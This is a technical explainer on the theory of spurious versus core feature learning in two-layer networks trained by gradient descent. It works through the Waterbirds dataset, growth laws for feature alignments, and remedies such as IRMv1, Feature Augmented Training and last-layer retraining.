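# How two-layer neural networks learn spurious and core features under gradient descent

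## What are spurious and core features, and how does the theory model their growth?

Often more than one part of a classifier's input predicts the label. The core feature is the part that determines the true label and would still do so in data from a different source. A spurious feature agrees with the label on most training examples but does not determine it. When the spurious feature is easier to learn, neural networks tend to learn it first, and they can rely on it so heavily that they misclassify examples where it disagrees with the label. A small body of mathematical work studies how both features are learned in two-layer networks, which are simple enough for proofs but still nonlinear.

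The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto a background from another, and is labeled "waterbird" (such as gulls, mallards and pelicans) or "landbird". In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so the background is a spurious feature and the bird is the core feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

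Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the group it classified least accurately. When they stopped the same training after one pass through the data instead of 300, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%. This is roughly what we would expect if the network learns backgrounds first and birds later, but class imbalance could also contribute. If 56 images are 5% of the waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about three to one, and a barely trained network may favour the more common class whatever the background.

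Some notation makes this precise. Write y for the true label and a for the label that the spurious feature suggests, each equal to +1 or −1. The majority group contains the examples with a = y, and the minority group those with a = −y. The majority share, α, is the fraction of training examples in the majority group. Worst-group accuracy is usually the lowest accuracy over the four combinations of y and a:

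min over (y, a) of P[the network predicts y, given y and a].

A classifier that always outputs a has average accuracy α, which may look excellent, and worst-group accuracy zero.

### What the models of the data have in common

Most of the theory comes from three papers, which use artificial data with the same components: a label, a core part that always identifies the label, a spurious part that carries an attribute *a*, and noise unrelated to the label or *a*.

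*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds each input from three patches, loosely like regions of an image. One patch is β_c·y·v_c, where v_c is a fixed unit vector and β_c is the strength of the core feature. Another is β_s·a·v_s, where v_s is a direction perpendicular to v_c. The third is Gaussian noise. The patches come in any order, so the network cannot find the core feature by its position.

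*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) instead uses strings of +1s and −1s. Some entries determine the label through a function f_c, others determine the spurious feature through a function f_s, and the rest are irrelevant. Each string is drawn so that the two functions agree with probability α. In the main case, both functions are parities, each the product of a set of entries. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) also uses ±1 strings. The label is −x₁x₂, an XOR, which depends on whether the first two entries differ and can't be predicted from either one alone. The spurious feature is the third entry, x₃.

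These set-ups vary three things: the strength of each feature, its complexity, and the majority share. Strength is the size of a feature's signal in the input. For example, Deng and colleagues set β_s = 1 and β_c = 0.2 in their main synthetic experiment. Complexity is how much gradient training a network needs to learn the feature on its own, so a product of ten entries is more complex than a product of four. None of the three papers varies all three at once. Deng and colleagues give both features the same simple form and change their strengths, while in the ±1 models every entry has the same size and only complexity and majority share change. "Easier to learn" therefore means different things in different theorems. Qiu and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier work, where simplicity sometimes meant less noise and sometimes meant fewer linear pieces needed to separate the classes.

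Qiu and colleagues use λ for the majority share, so a larger λ means a stronger spurious correlation. LaBonte and Muthukumar use it for the minority share, which reverses that relationship. The formulas below use α instead. They also use b_j for a neuron's output weight, because a already stands for the spurious label.

| Quantity | Common symbol | Deng and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | LaBonte and Muthukumar |
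|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share | α | α | λ | 1 − λ |
| Minority share | 1 − α | 1 − α | 1 − λ | λ |
| A 95% majority | α = 0.95 | α = 0.95 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.05 |
| Spurious label | a | a | f_s | x₃ |
| Output weight of neuron j | b_j | fixed at 1 | a_j | a_j |
| Name for the core feature | core | core | core | signal |

### The network and one step of training

A two-layer network contains p neurons. Neuron j has a weight vector w_j, takes the inner product of w_j with the input x, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The output layer adds up the results:

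f(x) = Σ_j b_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩).

The network predicts the sign of f(x). Qiu and colleagues use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use ReLU, and they divide the sum by p. Deng and colleagues apply every neuron to every patch and use the activation σ(z) = z³. Practitioners rarely use a cube, but it is a simple nonlinearity that keeps the algebra short.

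The margin of an example is z = y·f(x). It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and larger when the network is more confident. All three papers train on the logistic loss,

ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

which two of them multiply by two, a change that only rescales the step size. Gradient descent averages this loss over N examples and moves each weight vector a small distance η in the direction that lowers the average fastest. By the chain rule, one step is

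w_j ← w_j + (η/N) Σ_i g_i · y_i ∇f(x_i), with g_i = 1/(1 + e^(z_i)),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to w_j. The factor g_i comes from the slope of the loss, and it sets how hard example i pushes on the weights. At margin 0 it equals one half. At margin 2 it is about 0.12, and at margin 5 it is below 0.01. An example that the network gets badly wrong has a g_i close to 1. Training therefore concentrates on what the network still gets wrong, and examples that it already classifies with confidence contribute almost nothing.

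This matters for the core feature because both features share the same examples. Suppose, leaving noise aside, that the core part of the input adds C to the margin of every example. The spurious part adds some amount S on the majority group and subtracts it on the minority group. The two groups then have margins

C + S (majority) and C − S (minority).

Suppose 95% of the training examples are in the majority and the network has learned only the background, so C = 0 and S = 3. Each majority example's g_i has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, while each minority example's has risen to about 0.95. Because minority examples are rare, the average over the training set is only about 0.09. Every example pushes the core feature in the right direction, but the total push has dropped to less than a fifth of its starting value because most images now produce little gradient, even though the birds in them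 are as informative as before. The spurious feature has also nearly stopped growing, because the majority pushes it up (0.95 × 0.047) about as hard as the minority pushes it down (0.05 × 0.953).

### What it means for a neuron to learn a feature

The alignment of a neuron with a feature direction v is the inner product ⟨w_j, v⟩. In Deng and colleagues' model, a neuron that reads the core patch outputs (β_c·y·⟨w_j, v_c⟩)³. Since y is ±1, its cube is y again, and the whole network computes

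f(x) = Σ_j [ y β_c³⟨w_j, v_c⟩³ + a β_s³⟨w_j, v_s⟩³ + ⟨w_j, ξ⟩³ ],

where ξ is the noise patch. Multiplying by y turns the first term into C and the second into ±S, so both quantities are sums of cubed alignments scaled by cubed strengths. Training starts from small random weights, which leaves every alignment close to zero. The network has learned a feature once some neuron's alignment is large enough for that feature's term to matter in the sum. One well-aligned neuron can be enough, which is why Deng and colleagues track the largest alignment across neurons.

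Alignment also simplifies the mathematics, because taking the inner product of the gradient step with v_c or v_s reduces a high-dimensional update to an update of one number. In the cubic model, the core and spurious alignments then affect each other only through the factors g_i. ReLU networks are harder to analyse because the combined inner product determines whether a neuron is active, and a large spurious weight can determine this regardless of the core entries.

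When the label is an XOR, neurons have no single direction v_c to align with. The smallest ideal network for LaBonte and Muthukumar's label has four neurons. Two have positive output weights and respond when the first two input entries differ, and two have negative output weights and respond when they match. Their paper splits each neuron's weight vector into four pieces: the direction useful to neurons with its output sign, the direction useful to neurons with the opposite sign, the spurious entry, and everything else. Most of the proof consists of bounds on how fast each piece grows. Qiu and colleagues sort neurons by their weights late in training into spurious neurons, whose weights lie mainly on the spurious entries, and core neurons, whose weights lie mainly on the core entries.

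A hidden layer can contain a feature that the output barely uses. To detect such features, Qiu and colleagues also refit the output weights alone on balanced data, a procedure called last-layer retraining.

### Why the hidden weights have to move

Much of the theory of neural networks avoids tracking alignments by assuming that the hidden weights hardly change. For a very wide network at a suitable scale, one can replace f with its linear approximation around the initial weights. The gradients of f at initialisation then act as fixed features, and training only changes how much each contributes to the output. The inner products between those gradients form the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and researchers call this regime lazy training. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) states that a network cannot learn features while its kernel is frozen.

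Such an approximation can still correctly predict which feature is learned first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in the NTK regime, the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training. But the approximation omits the feedback from a feature's own growth. In Deng and colleagues' network, each step increases an alignment in proportion to its current square, so a modest lead compounds into a very large one, whereas a frozen kernel fixes the rates at the start. A neuron also cannot become a spurious or core neuron if its weights stay at their initial values. In experiments, *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) reports that the early preference for easy examples is much more pronounced when networks learn features than when they train lazily. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026)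 describes a popular view in which learning first finds the few directions that matter and then fits within them, and lazy training lacks the first step.

Models with fixed features have been more useful for explaining where training ends. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained only the output layer on top of random ReLU features. Their synthetic data had a 90% majority and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, and the training loss gave extra weight to the minority. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the spurious signal with pure noise, increasing model size no longer worsened this error. Their explanation is that a large model can fit all the training data whichever feature it relies on, and that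 relying on the spurious one leaves fewer examples to memorise.

That account covers which final solution the network reaches, but not when each feature appears. Memorisation also makes the features harder to observe, because a network can fit a waterbird on land without having learned much about waterbirds. LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid this problem with online training, which uses fresh examples at every step, as do Qiu and colleagues in their main experiments. Deng and colleagues use a fixed training set.

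### The questions about growth

We can now ask which alignment grows first from a small random start, and how fast the other grows after the first has shrunk the factors g_i on most of the data. We can also ask whether the core alignment C eventually exceeds the spurious alignment S, at which point the network begins to classify the minority group correctly.

The proofs are most complete on which feature grows first. Deng and colleagues' theorem covers training only until about when the network has learned the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues analyze what happens later, but they assume the network's state at the start of each phase instead of deriving it. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the core feature stays suppressed for a long stretch of training when the minority share is close to zero. They also give evidence, which they describe as preliminary, that the core feature can overtake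 the spurious one when the minority share is larger.

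## How do feature strength and group imbalance decide which feature grows first?

In Deng and colleagues' model, the gradient determines how fast each feature grows. Early in training, the growth rate is proportional to β_c³ for the core feature and to β_s³(2α − 1) for the spurious one. The network usually learns the feature with the higher rate first. Growth speeds up as an alignment gets larger, so the slower feature has often barely grown by then.

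### Details of the model

Each input has a core patch β_c·y·v_c, a spurious patch β_s·a·v_s and a noise patch ξ. The two labels are equally likely, and α is above 1/2. The noise is a d-dimensional Gaussian vector with variance σ_p²/d in each coordinate, so its typical length is about σ_p however large d is.

The network is convolutional because each of its J neurons applies the same weights to every patch. Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*, use the same kind of network and explain why the activation is cubic. With output weights fixed at 1, squared activations would add up to an output that is never negative, so the network could not predict the label −1. The cube is the lowest nonlinear power that avoids this.

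The weights start as independent Gaussian draws with a small standard deviation σ_0. In the theorem, σ_0 shrinks as d grows, while J grows only like a power of log d.

### From the gradient to a growth law

Write c_j = ⟨w_j, v_c⟩ for neuron j's core alignment and s_j = ⟨w_j, v_s⟩ for its spurious alignment. The gradient of ⟨w_j, x⟩³ with respect to w_j is 3⟨w_j, x⟩²x. On the core patch, the square removes the sign of y, and multiplying by the label gives

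y · 3β_c²c_j² · β_c y v_c = 3β_c³c_j² v_c.

The same calculation on the spurious patch gives

y · 3β_s²s_j² · β_s a v_s = 3β_s³(ya)s_j² v_s.

The factor ya is +1 for majority examples and −1 for minority examples. Let G_maj be the sum of the factors g_i over the majority group divided by N, the size of the whole training set, and let G_min be the same for the minority group. One step of gradient descent then changes the alignments as follows:

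c_j ← c_j + 3ηβ_c³(G_maj + G_min)c_j²

s_j ← s_j + 3ηβ_s³(G_maj − G_min)s_j².

Every example pushes the core alignment up, but minority examples push the spurious alignment down. At the start of training the network's outputs are close to zero, so every g_i is close to 1/2. That makes G_maj + G_min equal to 1/2 and G_maj − G_min equal to (2α − 1)/2. Both updates now have the form

x_{t+1} = x_t + ηA·x_t²,

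with A = β_c³ for the core feature and A = β_s³(2α − 1) for the spurious one. (Both updates also contain a factor of 3/2, which we can absorb into η.)

The gradient scales with the cube of a feature's strength because the patch appears twice in the squared inner product and once in the gradient's direction. Group imbalance determines how much of the push on the spurious alignment cancels out. If 98 of every 100 examples are in the majority, the two minority examples cancel two of them, leaving 96 to increase the alignment.

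These updates leave out an effect of the noise. The noise patch is not exactly perpendicular to v_c or v_s, so it shifts both alignments slightly at each step. These shifts have random signs and largely cancel over many examples, and Deng and colleagues drop them. Jelassi and Li avoid the problem by drawing their noise perpendicular to the feature.

### Why a small lead becomes a large one

When the steps are small, the recursion closely follows the differential equation dx/dt = ηA·x². Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls at the constant rate ηA, so

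x_t = x_0 / (1 − ηA·x_0·t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(ηA·x_0), and the alignment grows without bound as t approaches that time. The alignment stays small for most of this period, since the first doubling takes half of the total time, the second takes a quarter, and so on.

Suppose β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.98. The core rate is 1 and the spurious rate is 8 × 0.96 = 7.68. If both alignments start at the same positive value, they grow like this:

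| Share of the spurious feature's runaway time | Spurious alignment (multiple of start) | Core alignment (multiple of start) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.13 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.15 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.15 |

At the runaway time, the core alignment is only 1/(1 − 1/7.68) ≈ 1.15 times its starting value, no matter how large the spurious alignment has become.

A much smaller difference in rates has a similar effect. If the rates are 1 and 1.1, the slower alignment has grown about elevenfold by the time the faster one has grown a thousandfold. The squared term therefore turns a 10% difference in speed into a roughly hundredfold difference in size. Under ordinary exponential growth with the same rates, the slower alignment would have grown about 530-fold, and the network would have learned both features at roughly the same time.

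Smaller initial weights also widen the gap between the two alignments. If both start at the same value, the slower one stays within a fixed multiple of that value, while the faster one rises to a fixed size.

Deng and colleagues take this argument from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020). The argument resembles the analysis of the tensor power method, which finds one component of a tensor (a many-dimensional array of numbers) by repeatedly applying the tensor to a vector. For a tensor with three indices, each round squares the vector's coefficient on every component and multiplies the result by that component's weight, so one component soon dominates.

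In a real network the alignment stays finite. Once β_s·s_j is around 1 for some neuron, the spurious feature noticeably changes the margins, so the factors g_i move away from 1/2 and the simple recursion no longer applies.

### The theorem

Theorem 2.2 in Deng and colleagues' paper makes this precise for gradient descent on a fixed training set. It covers a period of

T_0 = Θ̃(1/(ηβ_s³σ_0))

steps. The symbol Θ̃ means "of this order, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in d". This is the runaway time from above, with σ_0 as the starting value and β_s³ as the rate. For every neuron and every step before T_0, the theorem bounds the growth of both alignments:

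Θ̃(η)·β_s³(2α − 1)·s_j² ≤ change in s_j ≤ Θ̃(η)·β_s³α·s_j²

Θ̃(η)·β_c³α·c_j² ≤ change in c_j ≤ Θ̃(η)·β_c³·c_j².

At T_0, with high probability, the largest spurious alignment is at least of order 1/β_s, while the largest core alignment is still of order σ_0, roughly its initial size. The spurious term then dominates the output, so the network predicts the spurious attribute a for nearly every input and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

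The factor 2α − 1 is missing from T_0 because the proof treats β_s³(2α − 1) as a constant. This factor matters when the groups are nearly balanced. At α = 0.55, the spurious feature takes about ten times as long to start growing rapidly as it would with no minority group.

The proof starts from the exact updates for c_j and s_j. It shows that g_i is nearly the same for all majority examples, because the noise contributes little to their margins, and that this common value stays of constant order until T_0. The values of g_i for minority examples are harder to control, so the proof uses only that each lies between 0 and 1. Setting them to 0 gives the coefficient α in the spurious upper bound and the core lower bound, and setting them to 1 gives the coefficients in the other two bounds.

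Given these bounds, a lemma from Allen-Zhu and Li compares the two recursions and shows that the slower alignment stays near its starting size. A second lemma, from Jelassi and Li, gives the time T_0. The comparison lemma applies only if the core rate shrinks towards zero as d grows while the spurious rate stays constant. The theorem therefore strictly covers only a core feature much weaker than the spurious one, and the paper's data model assumes that β_c is far below β_s. For a fixed ratio such as 7.68, the explicit solution above leads to the same conclusion, but it assumes that every g_i stays near 1/2.

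Deng and colleagues also assume, without proving it for their own data, that the neurons stay nearly unaligned with the noise throughout training. They take this assumption from Jelassi and Li's analysis, where the data contain no spurious feature.

The lower bound on the spurious feature's growth can also fail near the end of the period. When the spurious contribution S to the margin grows, g_i falls for majority examples and rises for minority examples. If the core feature still contributes nothing, the two pushes cancel when

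S = log(α/(1 − α)),

and the spurious feature stops growing. At α = 0.98 this happens at S ≈ 3.9, but at α = 0.6 it happens at S ≈ 0.4. The lower bound is therefore only reliable while S is well below this level. This probably doesn't change the main result, since the alignment spends almost the whole period near its starting size.

### Two conditions and the gap between them

Deng and colleagues draw two conditions from these bounds:

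- The network learns the spurious feature first if β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1).
- The network learns the core feature first if β_c > β_s.

The first condition compares the slowest possible spurious growth with the fastest possible core growth. The second compares the slowest core growth, β_c³α, with the fastest spurious growth, β_s³α, so α cancels.

Because strength is cubed, a small advantage in strength can make up for a large minority group. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature meets the first condition if it is about 4% stronger than the core feature. At α = 0.8 it has to be about 19% stronger, at α = 0.7 about 36% stronger, and at α = 0.55 more than twice as strong. If the groups are exactly balanced, the spurious feature's early growth rate is zero at any strength, and Deng and colleagues base their proposed training method on this. The exponent comes from the activation function. For lazy training,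 *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives a condition with β in place of β³.

Some cases meet neither condition. For example, if β_c = 1, β_s = 1.2 and α = 0.7, then β_s³(2α − 1) = 1.728 × 0.4 ≈ 0.69. This is below β_c³ = 1, so the first condition fails. The second fails because the core feature is weaker than the spurious feature.

In the early gradients, the core rate is 1 and the spurious rate is 0.69, so from equal starts the core alignment runs away first. By then the spurious alignment has grown to about 3.2 times its starting value. The network learns the core feature first, even though it is weaker, because the gradients from 30 of every 100 examples oppose the spurious feature and cancel those from another 30. With the same strengths, the spurious feature would have the higher rate only if α were above about 0.79.

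We can also check whether the order might reverse later in the run. Apart from the strengths, the spurious feature's speed relative to the core feature's is

(G_maj − G_min)/(G_maj + G_min).

This ratio starts at 2α − 1. Growth in the core feature lowers g_i equally for both groups, so the ratio doesn't change. Growth in the spurious feature lowers g_i for the majority and raises it for the minority, so the ratio falls. The spurious feature's speed relative to the core feature is therefore highest at the start, and if the core feature starts out growing faster, it continues to grow faster.

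When the two features start equal, the first condition is close to the true dividing line. The second is safe but stricter than necessary, because it comes from a bound that leaves out how the minority group reduces the spurious feature's growth. I'd still treat the exact boundary as a calculation about the simplified dynamics. The theorem can't determine which feature grows first when their rates are similar, because the constants hidden in its bounds could be larger than the difference between the rates.

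### What unequal random starts do

So far both alignments have started at the same value, but in practice each neuron starts with different random alignments. The updates contain a square, so they are never negative early in training. For each feature, about half the neurons start with a negative alignment, which therefore rises towards zero and slows down as it gets close. The neurons with the largest positive alignments matter most because their alignments are the first to grow rapidly.

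The runaway time is 1/(ηA·x_0), so what counts is the rate multiplied by the best starting alignment. Writing c_0 and s_0 for the largest initial core and spurious alignments, the network learns the core feature first if

β_c³·c_0 > β_s³(2α − 1)·s_0.

In the earlier example, with rates 1 and 7.68, this would require c_0 to be more than 7.68 times s_0. With 40 neurons that practically never happens, because the largest of 40 Gaussian draws is usually close to 2.2σ_0 for both features.

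Chance matters more when the rates are similar. In the example with rates 1 and 0.69, the spurious feature grows large first if s_0 is more than about 1.45 times c_0. With 40 neurons and independent starts, I estimate this happens in about one run in nine. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore learn different features first solely because their initial weights differ.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this, called "view lottery winning". In their data, each class has two features, and most examples contain both. Their activation function behaves like x^q near zero. A feature grows first when its best initial alignment exceeds the other's by a factor that depends on the ratio of their rates raised to the power 1/(q − 2). At q = 3 this is the rule above. At higher q, the ratio of rates matters less and the random initialization matters more.

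In that setting, the losing feature stays near its initial size through all the later stages of training. We can't assume the same for a core feature, because the spurious feature that the network learned first predicts the wrong label on minority examples. In the earlier setting, the network can memorise the few examples that have only one of the two features.

### The synthetic runs

Deng and colleagues tested their predictions on data drawn from their own model. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples with d = 50, α = 0.98 and σ_p = 0.78, and shuffled the patches in each example. They trained a network of 40 neurons by plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

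In the first case, β_c = 0.2 and β_s = 1. The trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 0.00% and an average accuracy of 97.71%, close to the 98% we would expect from a network that always outputs a. Adding momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, did not change either accuracy. The spurious alignment rose quickly as the training loss fell, while the core alignment barely changed.

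The second case used the opposite strengths, β_c = 1 and β_s = 0.2, and kept α at 0.98. This time the core alignment grew and the spurious one did not. The paper plots the alignments for this case but gives no accuracy figures. Still, the plot shows that a 98% majority is not enough by itself to make the network learn the spurious feature first.

Neither run is near the boundary. In the first run the rates are 0.008 and 0.96, a ratio of 120, and in the second the core rate is about 130 times the spurious one. With gaps this wide, almost any theory in which the stronger feature grows faster would predict the same outcomes. The runs don't test whether the growth rate depends on the cube of feature strength, or whether the boundary depends on 2α − 1. A better test would fix β_c, vary β_s and α around the predicted boundary, and repeat each setting with many random initializations.

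### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers training only up to T_0, so it doesn't establish whether the core feature recovers afterwards. In the simplified updates, the core alignment never stops growing, but it grows slowly once the spurious feature has shrunk the factors g_i on most of the data.

The first synthetic run doesn't settle the question either. Deng and colleagues say they trained all models until convergence, and their plots cover about 400 steps. If both features started with equal alignment and the core rate were 0.008, the core feature would need about 120 times as many steps as the spurious feature took, even if the factors g_i never shrank. A network could therefore look fully trained long before its core alignment began to grow rapidly.

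The network may instead memorise the minority examples before it learns the core feature. Jelassi and Li prove that something similar happens when every example contains the same feature but a small fraction contain it only weakly. Gradient descent first learns the feature from the strong examples. The gradient then becomes small, and the network fits the weak examples by memorising their noise. It reaches zero training loss but misclassifies new weak examples. Their data have no feature that points to the wrong label, so the result doesn't apply directly here. LaBonte and Muthukumar study online training, which rules out memorisation, and describe their analysis as the first end-to-end account of spurious feature learning in two-layer ReLU networks trained this way.

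On real images, plain training does not usually end with a worst-group accuracy of zero. Deng and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds this way, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% and an average accuracy of 97.1%, so it had learned a good deal about birds. However, the network started from pretrained weights and may have had useful bird features before it saw any Waterbirds images, whereas the theorem assumes small random weights.

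## What changes when the core feature also predicts the label imperfectly?

So far the core feature has matched the label on every training example. In real data it may not, because annotators make mistakes or an image doesn't show enough to determine the label. Let q be the share of training examples on which the core feature agrees with the recorded label. If q = 0.75 and α = 0.85, a classifier that uses only the core feature gets 75% of the training labels right, and one that uses only the spurious feature gets 85%. The spurious feature is then the better predictor of the training labels, so we don't need a bias towards simple features to explain why a network relies on it. A training method that only removes such a bias wouldn't fix the problem.

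### Ordinary training with two noisy features

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with training data from several environments, which are sources with different conditions, such as separate hospitals. The core feature agrees with the label equally often in every environment, but the reliability of the spurious feature varies. In the paper's main example, the core feature agrees with the label on 75% of examples (q = 0.75). The spurious feature agrees on 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, so α = 0.85 overall.

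Both features have strength 1 and sit in the same patch of the input, while a second patch contains only noise. Each neuron takes both patches as input, and the output weights stay fixed. The main theorem uses the activation σ(z) = z, which makes the network linear and equivalent to logistic regression, a one-layer classifier.

Let C and S again be the amounts that the core and spurious features contribute to the margin. Each feature now adds its amount when it agrees with the label and subtracts it otherwise. Early in training, C therefore grows in proportion to 2q − 1, while S still grows in proportion to 2α − 1. In the example, these factors are 0.5 and 0.7.

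The theorem covers the case where both features are right more than half the time and α is sufficiently larger than q. With enough data, small initial weights, little noise and a suitable step size, both contributions converge, and the spurious one grows more at every step. The proof tracks S + C and S − C instead of S and C. The sum changes only because of examples on which both features are right or both are wrong, and the difference changes only because of examples on which exactly one is right. This gives two separate recursions, each with a single unknown, and they settle at

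C = log(q/(1 − q)) and S = log(α/(1 − α)).

C and S are the log-odds that each feature is right, which are the correct weights for combining two independent clues. In the example, C is about 1.10 and S is about 1.73. When the features disagree, the network follows the spurious one, which is correct in about 65% of those training examples. More data or more training steps would not change this.

The network has still learned a good deal about the core feature, which Chen and colleagues use to explain why last-layer retraining can work so well. But the two features grow together here because the activation is linear. In the cubic network of the previous section, with the same speeds and equal starting alignments, the core alignment would have grown only 3.5-fold by the time the spurious alignment diverged.

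Chen and colleagues sketch an extension to nonlinear activations, but it relies on a result about lazy training with squared loss and covers only the early steps. Lazy training removes the compounding, so we can't tell from the sketch whether a network that learns features would also learn the core and spurious ones at similar speeds.

### How the IRMv1 penalty acts on each feature

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same output layer is optimal in every environment. The spurious feature fails this requirement because its reliability changes between environments. IRMv1 is a practical version that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss.

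To compute the penalty, imagine multiplying all the network's outputs by a number w, currently equal to 1. The derivative of environment e's loss with respect to w is −r_e, where

r_e = the average of g_i z_i over environment e,

and z_i is the margin of example i. If r_e is positive, the network is too cautious in that environment, and larger outputs would lower the loss. If r_e is negative, it is too confident. IRMv1 adds κ·Σ r_e² to the loss, where κ sets the weight of the penalty.

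In the example, the desired solution is C = log 3 ≈ 1.10 and S = 0, which makes r_e zero in both environments. But r_e is also zero for a network that outputs zero on every input, and a network with small random weights starts close to that solution. Near it, every g_i is about 1/2, so r_e is roughly half the average margin. When a useful feature grows, it raises the margin and therefore the penalty. If S stays at zero, the penalty rises as C grows and returns to zero only when C reaches log 3, so training would have to cross a barrier.

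Chen and colleagues prove that under a heavy enough penalty, both features stay close to zero during training. The values of r_e shrink exponentially at a rate proportional to κ, and training satisfies the penalty before the weights have moved much. The theorem allows smooth nonlinear activations and any number of environments. Their simulation of the linear network used κ = 10⁸.

The penalty acts differently after ordinary training has converged. The ordinary gradient is then zero, so the penalty alone determines the next step. With C = 1.10 and S = 1.73, the network has fitted the average reliability of 85%. We can calculate that r_e is about +0.058 in the 90% environment, where the network is too cautious, and −0.058 in the 80% environment, where it is too confident. The penalty then pushes each feature as follows:

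- Raising C makes the network more confident in both environments. This reduces the penalty in the 90% environment about 2.4 times as fast as it increases the penalty in the 80% environment, so C grows.
- Lowering S makes the network less confident in both. This reduces the penalty in the 80% environment about 1.8 times as fast as it increases the penalty in the 90% environment, so S shrinks.

Chen and colleagues prove that the next step has these two directions, but only for linear networks and these reliabilities. They also report that on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the accuracy reached with several invariance penalties depended heavily on how long ordinary training had run beforehand.

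According to one corollary, if a network has learned the spurious feature but almost none of the core feature, the next IRMv1 step makes the core contribution even smaller. This seems to hold when ordinary training stopped early, but not for every sizeable value of S. When C is near zero, raising it increases r_e in both environments. That raises the penalty if both values of r_e are positive, but r_e turns negative in the 80% environment once S exceeds log 4 ≈ 1.39. By the paper's own formulas, the overall push on C under a heavy penalty changes from negative to positive at S ≈ 1.56. With no core feature, S would settle at 1.73, so the core feature would start to grow there.

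### Feature Augmented Training

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), which tries to learn more features before applying a penalty such as IRMv1. After a first round of ordinary training, the algorithm splits the training set into correctly classified and misclassified examples. In the next round, it attaches a new output layer and trains the hidden layers on the misclassified examples and any earlier groups set aside for learning new features, minimising the largest loss among these groups. To retain the features already learned, it also keeps the old output layer's loss low on the correctly classified examples. Further rounds repeat the process. The experiments use a lighter version that stores only the latest split.

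This can work with a noisy core feature because, if the first network follows colour, its mistakes are the images with a misleading colour. The shape of the digit still gives the right label in about 75% of those images, so shape becomes the better predictor.

Chen and colleagues tested FeAT on a version of ColoredMNIST with the reliabilities from the example above. They froze the hidden layers and trained on top of them with IRMv1. Test accuracy was 59.8% with features from ordinary training, 70.3% with features from Bonsai, an earlier method for learning more varied features, and 70.6% with features from FeAT. An oracle reached 72.0%. In a second version, the digit predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the colour 75–80%. Test accuracy was then 73.8% with ordinary features, 76.7% with Bonsai and 82.3% with FeAT, against 86.6% for the oracle.

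FeAT's richer features did not by themselves stop the network from relying on colour. When the final stage was ordinary training instead of IRMv1, accuracy in the first version was 17.3%, well below chance. The output layer still gave colour the larger weight because colour predicted the training labels better.

The number of rounds also matters. In the first version, test accuracy was 11.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 10.1% after three. The third round probably learned colour again, from the images the second network got wrong. FeAT stops when accuracy on the earlier examples collapses, and this rule gave two rounds here.

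The gains were smaller on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. For example, FeAT raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, from 69.5% to 71.3% with a training method that minimises the worst group's loss. Last-layer retraining tests the core features more directly. On the five datasets where Chen and colleagues tried it, FeAT scored between 0 and 1.6 points higher than ordinary training, so ordinary training had already produced most of the features this test can detect.

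### When noise limits last-layer retraining

Chen and colleagues assume that the core feature remains usable even when the spurious one is more reliable. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, ask how well last-layer retraining can recover the core feature. Their label is a number instead of a class, and it equals a core signal plus noise of variance τ_c². In training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance τ_s². At test time, it is pure noise.

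Suppose the network puts weight s on the spurious feature and 1 − s on the core feature. The signal then cancels from the prediction error, which leaves a loss of

½[τ_c²(1 − s)² + τ_s²s²].

This is smallest when the core feature's share of the weight is

1 − s = τ_s²/(τ_c² + τ_s²).

If the spurious noise has twice the standard deviation of the core noise, the core feature gets 80% of the weight. If we swap the noise levels, the core feature gets 20%.

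The simplest network has one hidden neuron, which carries both features in this fixed mixture, so retraining the last layer can only rescale the neuron's output. If the core share is 20%, restoring the core signal to full size means multiplying the output by five, which also magnifies the noise from the spurious feature. The resulting test error is 1 + τ_c²/τ_s² times the best possible, which is five times here and 1.25 times if the noise levels are swapped.

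For wider networks, Ye and colleagues prove that the same factor is an upper bound when τ_c < τ_s, apart from a term that shrinks as training continues. When τ_c > τ_s, they prove a lower bound that grows with τ_c²/τ_s² but also depends on the final hidden weights. All their theorems are for two-layer linear networks trained with squared loss, infinite data and infinitely small steps.

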